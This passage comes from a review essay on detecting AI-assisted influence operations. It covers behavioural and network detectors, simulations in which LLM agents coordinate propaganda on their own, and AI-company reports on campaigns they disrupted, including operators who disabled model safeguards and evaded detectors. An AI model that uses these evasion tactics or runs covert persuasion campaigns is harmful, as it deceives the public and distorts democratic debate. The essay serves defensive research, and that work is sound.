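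Later work has used the same approach. *Israel-Hamas War on X* merged networks based on retweets, hashtags, links, wording and images. In one collection of posts, only the connections based on retweets and wording were strong enough to keep, so without wording the merged network would have contained only retweet connections. *Bridging the Narrative Divide* (2025) used one Chinese and one Iranian Twitter campaign to test a network method that accounts for changes over time. The method's ROC-AUC was 0.92 and 0.94, while networks based on similar text levelled off well below that.

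### Trolls recognised by what they do

A classifier can also judge each account by its sequence of actions, without reading its posts. Ezzeddine, Ayoub and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing influence campaigns in the age of LLMs*, recorded how other users treated an account and what it did in response. Other users could repost it, reply to or mention it, or ignore it. The account could then tweet, retweet, interact with someone or do nothing. This gives eleven combinations, excluding the one where neither side does anything.

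A neural network for sequence data labelled each stretch of 200 such steps as typical of a troll or of an ordinary user. An account's "troll score" is the share of its stretches labelled as typical of a troll. The researchers tested this method on 342 Internet Research Agency accounts and 1,981 other users who had discussed the 2016 American election.

The troll score separated the accounts with a ROC-AUC of about 0.91, while two older methods that used text scored above 0.99 on the same task. Ezzeddine and colleagues attribute the higher scores partly to mistakes that Russian speakers make in English, which a language model would remove. The text methods would therefore probably do worse on AI-written posts, but nobody has rerun the comparison with such posts, so we don't know whether they would fall below 0.91.

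Most of the trolls tweeted or retweeted regardless of how others reacted, and few joined discussions. When the classifier used only the accounts' own actions, without others' reactions, its ROC-AUC for single stretches fell from about 0.99 to 0.82, and it recognised almost none of the trolls' stretches. Outsiders lose data on these reactions when a platform suspends an account, because Twitter's archive contains what campaign accounts did but not how ordinary users responded. The method also needs accounts that get reactions. The researchers left out any with fewer than ten, which would exclude many of the new or ignored accounts that a campaign can easily create.

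A second test used 145 accounts from campaigns linked to Iran, Cuba, Uganda and other countries, all active around the 2020 American election, along with 400 ordinary users. The troll score's ROC-AUC fell to about 0.80, while the text methods still scored about 0.97 and 0.98.

In *Beyond Content*, Schneider, Yuan and Rizoiu (2026) got the opposite ranking on Reddit. They compared 99 of the agency's accounts with almost 12,000 other users from 2015 to 2018. From each user's history, they estimated how likely the user was to start a thread, comment, reply or wait in each situation, then trained a classifier on those probabilities. Its macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for trolls and for ordinary users, was 0.949, compared with 0.912 for a classifier based on text embeddings. Since nearly all the users were ordinary, the F1 for trolls alone was probably about 0.90 for the behavior classifier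 and 0.82 for the text classifier.

The behavioural classifier's advantage over the text classifier was greatest for new accounts. After three actions, it scored 0.914 and the text classifier 0.742. Trolls often began by opening several threads in quick succession, while newcomers to Reddit usually replied to existing ones. For half of the trolls, new threads made up about 85% of their actions.

The two studies disagree partly because they compared behaviour with different text methods. Ezzeddine and colleagues used text methods built to recognise Russian trolls, while Schneider and colleagues used general-purpose embeddings. The platforms also differ, since starting a thread on Reddit is unusual for a new user but posting a tweet is not. Neither study shows that behaviour is always more or less informative than text.

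Three of the 99 trolls repeatedly passed as ordinary users. They mostly replied to others, and Schneider and colleagues found no clear propaganda in their posts. Reddit may have identified them by mistake, or it may have used IP addresses or devices. In that case, Reddit used login records to find accounts that could not be detected from their text or public behaviour.

### Campaigns absent from the training data

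A detector trained on one country's trolls may learn habits that another country's trolls don't share. *Inductive detection of influence operations via graph learning* tested this with campaigns from Russia, China and Iran, training on two countries and testing on the third. The data covered 10,737 campaign accounts and 9,793 others, including journalists, academics and random users.

To exclude websites that the campaigns favoured, the researchers kept only those whose share of ordinary users' links was at least about twice their share of the campaigns' links. They then connected accounts that had shared the same link within 100 minutes of each other. Many earlier detectors looked for links shared within one minute, a pattern that platforms now catch routinely. The 100-minute window also includes much ordinary sharing.

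To describe an account's place in this network, they used simple measures, such as its number of connections, and a method called node2vec, which takes many random walks along the connections and gives similar lists of numbers to accounts that tend to appear on the same walks. A neural network trained on these features and the remaining websites had a ROC-AUC of 0.97 on the country left out of training, averaged over the three tests, with an F1 of 0.90. When it trained on an earlier campaign from the same country instead, the F1 was 0.91, so leaving the country out reduced performance very little. The network features had roughly ten times as much effect on the classifier's decisions as the websites did.

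Detectors need to be tested on campaigns they were not trained on. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, had an F1 of 0.975 on other accounts from the campaign it was trained on, but 0.87 on a later campaign from the same country and 0.81 on another country's campaigns. A test on the training campaign alone would have favored the random forest over the neural network, which scored 0.96 there.

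The main limitation is that the study included only campaign accounts that had shared at least 200 links and had links in common with at least two other accounts. The results therefore apply to campaigns that coordinate through links, and the detector would have nothing to analyse in an AI-run campaign that put its whole message in the text. Campaign behaviour also changes. The Chinese and Iranian campaigns that Twitter disclosed in 2019 rarely shared links at nearly the same time, but those disclosed in 2020 and 2021 did so much more than ordinary users.

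### When AI models run the accounts

All of these results come from campaigns run by people and simple scripts. No published study appears to test merged networks, action sequences or graph learning on a political campaign known to have been run by AI agents. The closest evidence comes from botnets and simulations. In the Telegram experiment, for example, detectors based on shared links and timing failed once AI-written campaigns left out the links and spread their posts out over time.

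*TRACE-Bot* (2026) combines text, profiles and action sequences to find bots run by language models. Among other things, it measures how much a compression program can shorten an account's record of actions. A record that alternates between posting and reposting all day compresses well because the program can store the pattern once. The method uses signs of machine-written text only as supporting evidence, since text from modern models can still evade detection.

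In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested whether AI agents would coordinate without a human directing them. They simulated a platform like X with 50 agents, all run by the language model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators told to promote a candidate and a hashtag. The other 40 had profiles based on real Twitter users, half of them sympathetic to the campaign and half opposed.

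The operators worked under three conditions. In the first, they knew the goal but not who their teammates were. In the second, they also had a list of their teammates. In the third, they reviewed their results every five rounds and proposed strategies, which another agent condensed into a ranked list of five. Each condition ran three times, for 50 rounds each time.

| Measure among the operators | Goal only | Teammates known | Joint planning | Ordinary agents |
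|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reposts that went to other operators | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.94 | – |
| Share of possible connections that existed | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 | – |
| Average similarity of their posts | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.61–0.63 |
| Overlap in what they reposted | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.11 |

The operators' posts and reposts both grew more alike with closer coordination, but the reposts changed much more. Their posts were already highly similar when they shared only a goal, and knowing their teammates or planning together raised that similarity by just 0.01 or 0.02. The overlap in their reposts was a quarter higher when they planned together than when they shared only a goal. Even without a list of teammates, the operators directed 82% of their reposts to one another, although only nine of the 49 other agents each could repost were operators. They could easily have recognised one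 another by the campaign's hashtag.

The similarity of 0.89 is the most interesting result for a content detector because it arose without copying or planning. It fits the expectation that a shared brief shows in the posts. But the ten operators had essentially the same prompt, while each ordinary agent had its own profile. A better test of whether similarity can distinguish a campaign from a movement would compare the operators with ordinary agents who sincerely supported the same candidate.

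Orlando and colleagues conclude that merely telling agents who their teammates are produces nearly as much coordination as joint planning. Some of this effect may come from instructions in the prompt instead of the teammates' names. The main text says these agents got no explicit coordination guidelines, but an appendix says the prompt naming their teammates contained explicit instructions for coordination. The simulation also used a random number generator to decide when agents acted, so it can't show whether AI agents fall into a recognisable posting rhythm.

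*USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns* (Ballon, 2026) reports that the team later found consistent results with 500 agents. The larger simulation makes it less likely that the agents coordinated only because there were few of them. The team did not test a detector in either simulation.

### Should behaviour replace content?

He, Shen and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* that content-based detectors will fail as AI text becomes indistinguishable from human writing. They propose looking instead at posting times, response delays, network structure and sudden shifts in a population's beliefs. Their paper sets out a research agenda and does not test a detector.

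The best argument for this view is that campaigns need some kinds of behaviour to succeed. *Inductive detection* points out that platforms promote posts that get an early response, so operators have a reason to amplify one another quickly even when this exposes them. Orlando and colleagues' agents did something similar without a human choosing the tactic. The best experimental evidence is probably Schneider and colleagues' result with three actions, because an early warning is more useful than a verdict after the election. Their simplest behavioural classifier still scored 0.909 after they replaced 40% of each user's actions with random ones.

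However, random actions are a weak imitation of a careful operator. Schneider and colleagues also simulated hijacked accounts, whose histories began with an ordinary user's behaviour and ended with a troll's. When 10% of the history was ordinary, detection from behaviour scored slightly higher than detection from text (0.901 against 0.881). At 50%, the two were about equal (0.861 and 0.866), and the behavioural results varied more.

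Software can evade detection better than random changes can. Even when each AI-run account interacts convincingly, the accounts may form a network that doesn't look human. When Bu and colleagues gave such accounts a tool that learns the structure of human networks, network-based detectors did much worse. *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* trains simulated operators to evade detectors, attract engagement, or both, while the detectors learn too.

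The behaviour of human trolls may also disappear along with their prose. Schoch and colleagues argue that trolls post on a central schedule and during office hours because they are employees who do as little as they can. If so, they may avoid replying for the same reason, since a good reply requires reading what someone else wrote. A language model can reply to everyone, at any hour, for very little money. The signals that worked best on Twitter and Reddit could therefore weaken for the same reason as copied text.

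He and colleagues also rely on evidence that people and programs can't tell whether a single message came from a machine. That evidence has little bearing on a search for accounts with similar posts. Ballon reports that Orlando and colleagues advise platforms to look less at individual posts and more at how accounts act together. This includes checking whether unconnected accounts push nearly identical narratives, which still requires comparing content.

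A campaign can make such comparisons harder by posting its message less often, but it may lose influence as a result. A simulation by He and colleagues staged a debate about abortion among 200 human-like agents and 80 AI agents that opposed the majority. When the AI agents posted every round, they noticeably increased the opposing side's share. When they posted every eighth round, the result was closer to that of a debate without them. Language models also played the human-like agents, so this is only suggestive evidence that posting rarely reduces a campaign's influence.

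Investigators' access to data matters as much as the accuracy of their methods. A platform can check a group of similar posts against logins and devices, so it has little reason to rely on text alone. Journalists and university teams can't do that, and they may not be able to collect reposts and reactions at scale either. Sometimes they have only the posts, perhaps as screenshots or an archived copy of a website. Their investigations therefore start with content, and links, registration records or the platform's own checks may later confirm or refute their suspicions.

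Schneider and colleagues recommend using behaviour alongside text and sending doubtful cases to an analyst. But Iannucci and colleagues' warning about groups of unconnected accounts still applies. Residents who oppose the wind farm may share an article on the evening it appears and make the same complaint about it. A content detector and a timing detector would then both flag these sincere people.

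## How AI-assisted campaigns have been exposed

Since 2025, AI companies, journalists and researchers have exposed a number of AI-assisted campaigns. Some investigations began with suspicious posts and others with a tip or a leak, but the published accounts often omit how they began. In most of these campaigns the operators used AI for only part of the work, so a detector that looked only for AI-written posts would have missed much of what they published.

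### A fake institute with copied articles

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how operators who very likely worked from Russia used ChatGPT to promote the International Burke Institute, which calls itself an "expert community" based in Israel. The investigation began with AI-generated posts on social media, though OpenAI doesn't say what made them stand out. The operators prompted ChatGPT in Russian to write comments, mostly in English, and told it to hide any sign that the writer was Russian. Some comments appeared under the institute's name and others from accounts that looked like ordinary users', on X, LinkedIn, Facebook, Substack and Telegram.

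OpenAI checked 36 articles that the institute's site credited to its experts and found that 34 were copies of texts published elsewhere. One article on migration came from the Migration Policy Institute, but the site attributed it to an Australian food scientist. The institute's articles did not come from OpenAI's models, and a detector of machine-written text would have been little use on them because academics had written them. Searching the web for a few sentences from each would probably have exposed the copying at once.

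Other texts on the site seem to be machine translations from a Slavic language. One refers to Germany's "traffic-light" coalition as the "Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for traffic light. ChatGPT had helped the operators hide traces of their own language in the posts, but such traces remained in the site's texts.

According to Brandt's *The Influence Operation That Ran on Borrowed Reputations*, Meta removed related activity from Facebook and Instagram after OpenAI shared what it knew. Meta also found that the operators had tried to place fake papers by invented authors on real academic sites. In an unsigned statement, the institute disputed the French newspaper Le Monde's reporting on the case but did not address UNICEF's denial that it was a partner. A few real people in Israel may have represented the institute at conferences, and OpenAI could not determine how they were connected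 to the operators in Russia.

### What the operators told their chatbot

An AI company can compare published posts with text that its own model produced. A match is much stronger evidence than similarity between two accounts, because the company also knows who asked for the text and what the instructions were. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that a post on X by the Russian state outlet Sputnik Africa exactly matched text from Claude, the company's model. Even small edits prevent an exact match, as happened when another of the Russian operators' headlines appeared slightly changed on the news site RIA Novosti.

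The prompts are especially useful when the posts look like ordinary opinion. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a campaign it named "Data Center Bandwagon". The operators probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial governments as clients. They used ChatGPT to write short comments and draw comic strips claiming that AI data centres were raising American families' electricity bills. Accounts on X then posted them with links to genuine news stories about the cost of power.

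This case closely resembles the wind farm example. Many Americans sincerely make the same complaint and share the same news stories, so a search for similar posts would find them too. The operators' prompts set them apart, since they wrote in Chinese while posing as Americans from various backgrounds. They also had ChatGPT edit their work reports. One report planned everyday personas for Facebook, backup accounts, and separate activity for each account so that the platform wouldn't notice the coordination. OpenAI doesn't say whether the comments, the reports or something else first led it to these users.

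OpenAI needs data centres, so it has an interest in drawing attention to foreign campaigns against them. However, its report describes the American debate over data centres as legitimate, and OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign spread beyond the campaign's own accounts. The case therefore provides little evidence of how much of the opposition to data centres is foreign.

In October 2026, OpenAI exposed a Russian campaign that it called "Dark Clark" and an Iranian one called "Bogus Bylines" in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russians used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors, and AI-made fakes were a minority of the work. Darren Linvill, who studies influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators had wanted a shortcut and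 that it "helped get them caught".

*OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research organisation, the Social Research Center, that recruited staff in Latin America. The staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians, and much of what the centre published was their own original research. ChatGPT helped to create fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, some of which circulated widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

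The most far-reaching episode seems to have depended on impersonation. The operators reported posing as a regional education authority in Peru and tricking schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet confirmed that one such event took place. After a Polish news report about it, a far-right member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's supporters from entering the country. A program that compared posts would have had almost no posts to compare until the story was in the news.

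The operators also took credit for events they had not caused. Internal reports are good evidence of what a campaign intended, but employees write them to impress their managers, so claims of success need outside confirmation.

The Iranian operators used AI more for the content itself. They invented seven journalists, had ChatGPT polish long articles and pitches to editors, and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026. A similarity search has few chances to find a match among six or seven articles a month spread over several names and publications. ChatGPT also wrote batches of social media comments, but these attracted little attention. Linvill thinks an Iranian campaign would have found it much harder a few years ago to write articles that legitimate outlets accepted. Neither NPR nor Antoniuk reports what first led OpenAI to either campaign.

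### Tips, staff and templates

Anthropic's report covers nine influence campaigns that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Outside tips alerted the company to two of them, and it found a third while investigating other campaigns in the same region. It attributes the discovery of the other six to internal detections or investigations but does not say what evidence revealed them.

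One of the tips came from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner. The tip concerned a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who supplied talking points and had Claude turn them into scripts, posts and graphics for a local radio station. Anthropic linked the operator to Politology, a Russian organisation that grew out of Wagner's influence work. OpenAI's evidence suggested that Dark Clark was also connected to Politology.

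The operator also used Claude to manage human employees. Claude drafted contracts that required loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, wrote criteria for scoring staff articles, and recommended which employees to keep or dismiss. Schoch and colleagues theorize that hired propagandists copy text because close supervision costs too much. If a model can score every article, supervision becomes cheap, and even a campaign with human writers may copy less. But writers who know the scoring criteria have more reason to include the same talking points.

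The second tip came from OpenAI, which had noticed a banned user returning to its service. The tip led Anthropic to an operator in Kenya who asked Claude for batches of exactly 50 tweets and told it to make them look spontaneous. Many of the tweets praised the energy minister for stopping an increase in electricity prices. The operator had chosen the messages and hashtags beforehand and often drafted the tweets too, so Claude mainly made them more varied and numerous.

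The same operator used the same template to promote shops, in one case putting a link in every fifth post. An analyst who found that pattern would have connected the political posts to the advertisements and might reasonably have concluded that the whole network was commercial. That would have been true in the sense that the operator seems to have sold both services. An analyst can therefore identify the supplier from a template without learning who the client was.

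### Seventy news sites and three minutes

Content recently helped expose a campaign involving LKM Company, a French advertising agency. Anthropic traced about 70 fake news sites to the agency, along with an X account for each site and more than 250 accounts that commented on their posts. The sites published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Claude wrote some from scratch and rewrote others from genuine journalism, always to a fixed format with exact character limits and three or four internal links.

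On 11 September 2025, several of the sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of one another. Anthropic says it detected signs of coordination here, but doesn't make clear whether something else had already drawn its attention to the sites. The operators had adjusted the tone for different regions, but the articles were still recognisably the same.

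This is encouraging for a search by meaning, but the case also depends on timing. Genuine outlets that use the same news agency often publish similar articles, sometimes within minutes of each other. Shared infrastructure made the connection much more certain. LKM registered the sites from France within ten weeks and ran them all from one deployment, which investigators could tie to a single Claude account.

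LKM also rewrote the same story with opposite political slants for different audiences. A classifier that identifies a campaign by its slant would separate such articles. A search based on embeddings might still connect them, because embeddings often reflect topic more than opinion.

A search for one storyline would have found few of the network's articles. Only 318, fewer than 4% of the total, were about the Democratic Republic of Congo, although Anthropic found signs that a client with a stake in the conflict there might have paid for the work. The rest served other political aims or made the sites look like ordinary news outlets.

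Other campaigns in Anthropic's report also had similarities in their public posts. Accounts in a campaign that Anthropic attributes to officials of the United Arab Emirates posted near-identical graphics about Sudanese Islamists on 4 June 2026. A network aligned with the Iranian exile group MEK replaced the 2022 protest slogan "Woman, Life, Freedom" with the group's version, "Woman, Resistance, Freedom". A detector that gives rare phrases more weight would flag posts with the altered slogan, including those by the group's sincere supporters, who use it openly.

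Public detectors could not have seen some of the MEK-aligned network's work. Its operators had Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist, imitate his style, and hold live conversations with his contacts. Anthropic linked the operators to the group even though they shared no account infrastructure, partly because the same playbook appeared in each workspace. Across several campaigns, Anthropic also found instruction files that operators reused almost word for word over hundreds of sessions. These files serve the same purpose as the briefs in St Petersburg, but they also let people produce consistent material without coordinating with one another or knowing who else is involved.

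### Campaigns without a company watching the prompts

An AI company has records of what its models generate, but not of where users publish it. One operator in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts and a program called "fake_news_3.py" to generate at least 1,500 headlines and 300 false stories for livestreams aimed at rural viewers. Anthropic had the program's output and found matching videos on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok, but could not identify all the channels that had published the material.

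OpenAI had no prompts to examine for a group of X accounts that falsely claimed ChatGPT had leaked their users' data, because none of the accounts seems to have posted text from its models. It linked them through their behaviour to "Tech and Tariffs", a second Chinese campaign in its June report. The accounts repeatedly amplified that campaign's posts, and once, accounts from both groups quoted the same post by an unrelated user within a few hours of each other. No genuine-looking accounts quoted that post, which makes coincidence less likely.

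Banned operators can also move to another AI company. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) notes that a campaign Anthropic exposed that year came from an actor whose operation OpenAI had disrupted the year before. If operators run a downloaded model on their own machines, no AI company sees their prompts.

US officials and security researchers told the New York Times that groups in Iran, China and Israel had used freely available Chinese models to run agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns*). Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with false posts about politics, and coordinated the messages. In most cases the operators had turned off the models' safeguards. The officials called the campaigns crude.

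The Jerusalem Post's *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (2026) summarises the investigation and adds that American intelligence and cybersecurity experts traced the campaigns to state-backed groups in China and Iran and to two private Israeli firms. It doesn't say what the experts noticed first. If the agents' posts were as crude as the officials suggest, their content may have helped expose the campaigns, but intelligence agencies also have sources that outside researchers can't use.

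One of the firms, IntelEye of Tel Aviv, used the Chinese model DeepSeek to run about 1,000 accounts that posted both for and against Benjamin Netanyahu before the Israeli elections. Its co-founder, Maor Sellek, denied that this was an influence campaign and called it defensive research into how people could misuse weakly protected models. He said the company had bought 10,000 accounts, of which only about 1,000 worked, and that the agents were not very successful at boosting engagement. Posting on both sides is consistent with either a test or an attempt to inflame an argument, so the content alone can't show what the company intended.

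*The Era of A.I. Propaganda Has Arrived, and America Must Act* (2025), by Brett Goldstein and Brett Benson of Vanderbilt University, describes some 400 pages of leaked documents from GoLaxy, a Chinese company. According to the documents, GoLaxy collected data on social media users, built profiles of them, and used AI to run personas that adapted to their targets. It had worked on Hong Kong and Taiwan and had gathered profiles of members of the US Congress. The company disputed this account. The documents reveal more about the planned system than any set of posts could, but they are weak evidence of how many personas GoLaxy ran or how well those personas imitated people, because a company that wants to sell such a system has reason to exaggerate.

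In October 2025, Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, exposed PRISONBREAK, a network of more than 50 X accounts that urged Iranians to overthrow their government. On 23 June 2025, while Israel was bombing Evin Prison in Tehran, the network posted an apparently AI-generated video of the strike. Citizen Lab argued that the video appeared too early for someone to have made it in response to the news, so the operators probably knew of the attack in advance. It thought the most likely operator was an Israeli government agency or a contractor working closely with one, but it could not prove this. A detector of AI-generated video might have flagged the clip, but many innocent users shared it too, so the useful evidence was who posted it first and when.

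### First clues compared

The table covers eight campaigns or groups of campaigns. "Not stated" means that the published accounts cited here don't identify the first clue.

| Campaign | What AI produced | What people did | First clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Bandwagon | Comments, comic strips, edited images, work reports | Chose the message, news stories and personas | Not stated |
| International Burke Institute | Promotional posts, replies, channel logos | Built the site and filled it with copied articles | AI-generated posts, though what made them suspicious is not stated |
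| Dark Clark | Internal reports, fake documents, audio scripts | Ran a research centre, impersonated officials | Not stated |
| Bogus Bylines | Polished articles, pitches to editors, comments | Invented journalists and placed their articles | Not stated |
| LKM Company | Original and rewritten articles | Set up the sites, chose the political angles | Possibly near-identical articles published within three minutes |
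| Agent-run accounts | Posts, coordination and, in most cases, the accounts themselves | Set the goals, turned off safeguards | Not stated |
| GoLaxy | Adaptive personas, according to its documents | Designed and marketed the system | Leaked documents |
| PRISONBREAK | A video of a prison bombing, among other material | Apparently timed posts to military action | Uncertain, though the video's timing was important evidence |

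Repeated or AI-generated content was the first clue in at most two or three of these cases. Half of the first clues are unknown, so this doesn't show that such content seldom helps. AI companies have a good reason for not disclosing these clues, since an operator who learns which habit exposed a campaign can drop that habit. But outsiders then can't tell which detectors work. For example, Anthropic says that it has built new detections around a campaign's "behavioral signature", but analysts elsewhere have no way to test or copy them.

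The table also understates how much content matters later in an investigation. OpenAI used the posts to find the Burke Institute's copied articles, and Anthropic used matching text to trace Russian operators' work to news sites. Content can show how far a known campaign extends, even when it would never have raised suspicion by itself.

### Is most AI propaganda bad?

Many exposed campaigns were clumsy and had few readers. For *Cheap Tricks* (2025), Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, studied nine ongoing influence campaigns, including Chinese and Russian ones. It found that AI helped the operators publish more, but that much of the material was poor and drew little response from real users. The poor material included unconvincing synthetic newsreaders, awkward translations, and prompts published on sites by mistake. Anthropic likewise reports that most of the content it found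 had little or no genuine engagement.

OpenAI and Anthropic often rate reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one (activity confined to a single community on one platform) to six. Anthropic put the Kenyan campaign in category one and LKM in category two. OpenAI put the Burke Institute at the lower end of category three, because it used several platforms and showed some signs of reaching real people. Its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. The radio campaign in the Central African Republic reached category four, mainly because it had a working radio station.

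These results overrepresent failed campaigns because poor work is easier to notice and AI companies sometimes remove a campaign before it has had time to build an audience. The Iranian articles were good enough for real editors to publish. NPR cites NBC News as finding that the Middle East Monitor had published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. Readers of DC Weekly found its AI-written articles about as persuasive as the copied ones. Even good writing may not change many minds, and the summary of DiResta (2026), in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, treats the effect of AI-assisted campaigns on public opinion as an open question.

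The low quality of exposed campaigns also does not reliably predict how easily a content detector will find future ones, because synthetic newsreaders and leaked prompts are among the easiest traces for an operator to remove.

Two Six Technologies, an American contractor that sells monitoring of foreign influence campaigns, has reported fewer posts and more images between 2024 and 2026. Any such count includes only the posts that a detector recognises. Operators may be replacing large amounts of text with smaller amounts of visual material, but if the detector was trained on earlier campaigns, it could also be missing posts written in a new way.

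Suppose a campaign publishes 8,000 text posts and 2,000 posts with images in each of two years. In the first year, a detector finds 80% of both kinds, so it counts 8,000 posts, 20% of them with images. In the second year, a language model writes the text, and the detector finds only 40% of the text posts but still 80% of those with images. It now counts 4,800 posts, a third of them with images. The campaign appears to have shrunk by 40% and shifted toward images, although it published the same number of each kind of post in both years.

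This wouldn't explain an increase in the absolute number of images, which could be real or the result of better image detection. To tell which, the company would need to run the same detector each year on a fresh sample of known posts, including some from campaigns unlike those in its training data. Two Six and Graphika both sell analysis of influence campaigns, so both benefit when clients take the threat seriously. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but it is a reason to ask for the detector's error rates.

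### Why exposed campaigns give no detection rate

The exposed campaigns prove that investigators catch some AI-assisted campaigns. They don't reveal what share get caught, because that requires the number of campaigns that nobody found:

$$\text{detection rate}=\frac{\text{exposed campaigns}}{\text{exposed campaigns}+\text{missed campaigns}}.$$

Exposed cases can also give a misleading picture of how campaigns work. In a hypothetical set of 100 campaigns, 60 use a company's hosted model and 40 run a model on their own machines. If AI companies expose half of the first group and outside investigators expose one in twenty of the second, the public learns of 30 campaigns that use hosted models and two that run their own. Hosted models then account for 94% of the exposed cases but only 60% of all campaigns.

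The same 32 cases would appear if there were 400 campaigns using private models and investigators exposed only one in 200 of them. The overall detection rate would be 32% in the first scenario and 7% in this one, and nobody could tell from the published reports which was true. The reports are also selective. Anthropic states that it chose its most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, so even the share of its cases that began with a tip is weak evidence about its investigations in general.

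Ecologists face a similar problem when they estimate how many fish live in a lake, and their method might help here. If two teams search independently, the share of the second team's finds that the first team had also found is an estimate of the first team's detection rate. With $n_1$ and $n_2$ campaigns found by each team and $m$ found by both, the estimated total is

$$N\approx\frac{n_1\,n_2}{m}.$$

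Suppose an AI company finds 20 campaigns and a platform finds 15, with five in common. The company found a third of the platform's campaigns. If it also found a third of all campaigns, the estimated total is 60, of which the two have found 30.

However, the teams do not find campaigns independently. Meta acted on the Burke Institute after OpenAI shared information, and OpenAI's tip led Anthropic to the Kenyan operator. If three of the five shared cases in the example came from tips, the platform found only 12 campaigns by itself, two of which the company had also found, and the estimate doubles to 120. It would still leave out any campaign that neither team could ever find, such as one with a private model and well-separated accounts.

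Measuring a detection rate therefore requires campaigns whose accounts are already known. If IntelEye's explanation is true, the company has a list of about 1,000 accounts that AI agents ran on real platforms. Comparing that list with the accounts the platforms removed would give a detection rate for one network, if the platforms hadn't learned of the network from the company or the press. The data would be valuable, but the company obtained it by exposing Israeli voters to fake accounts before an election.
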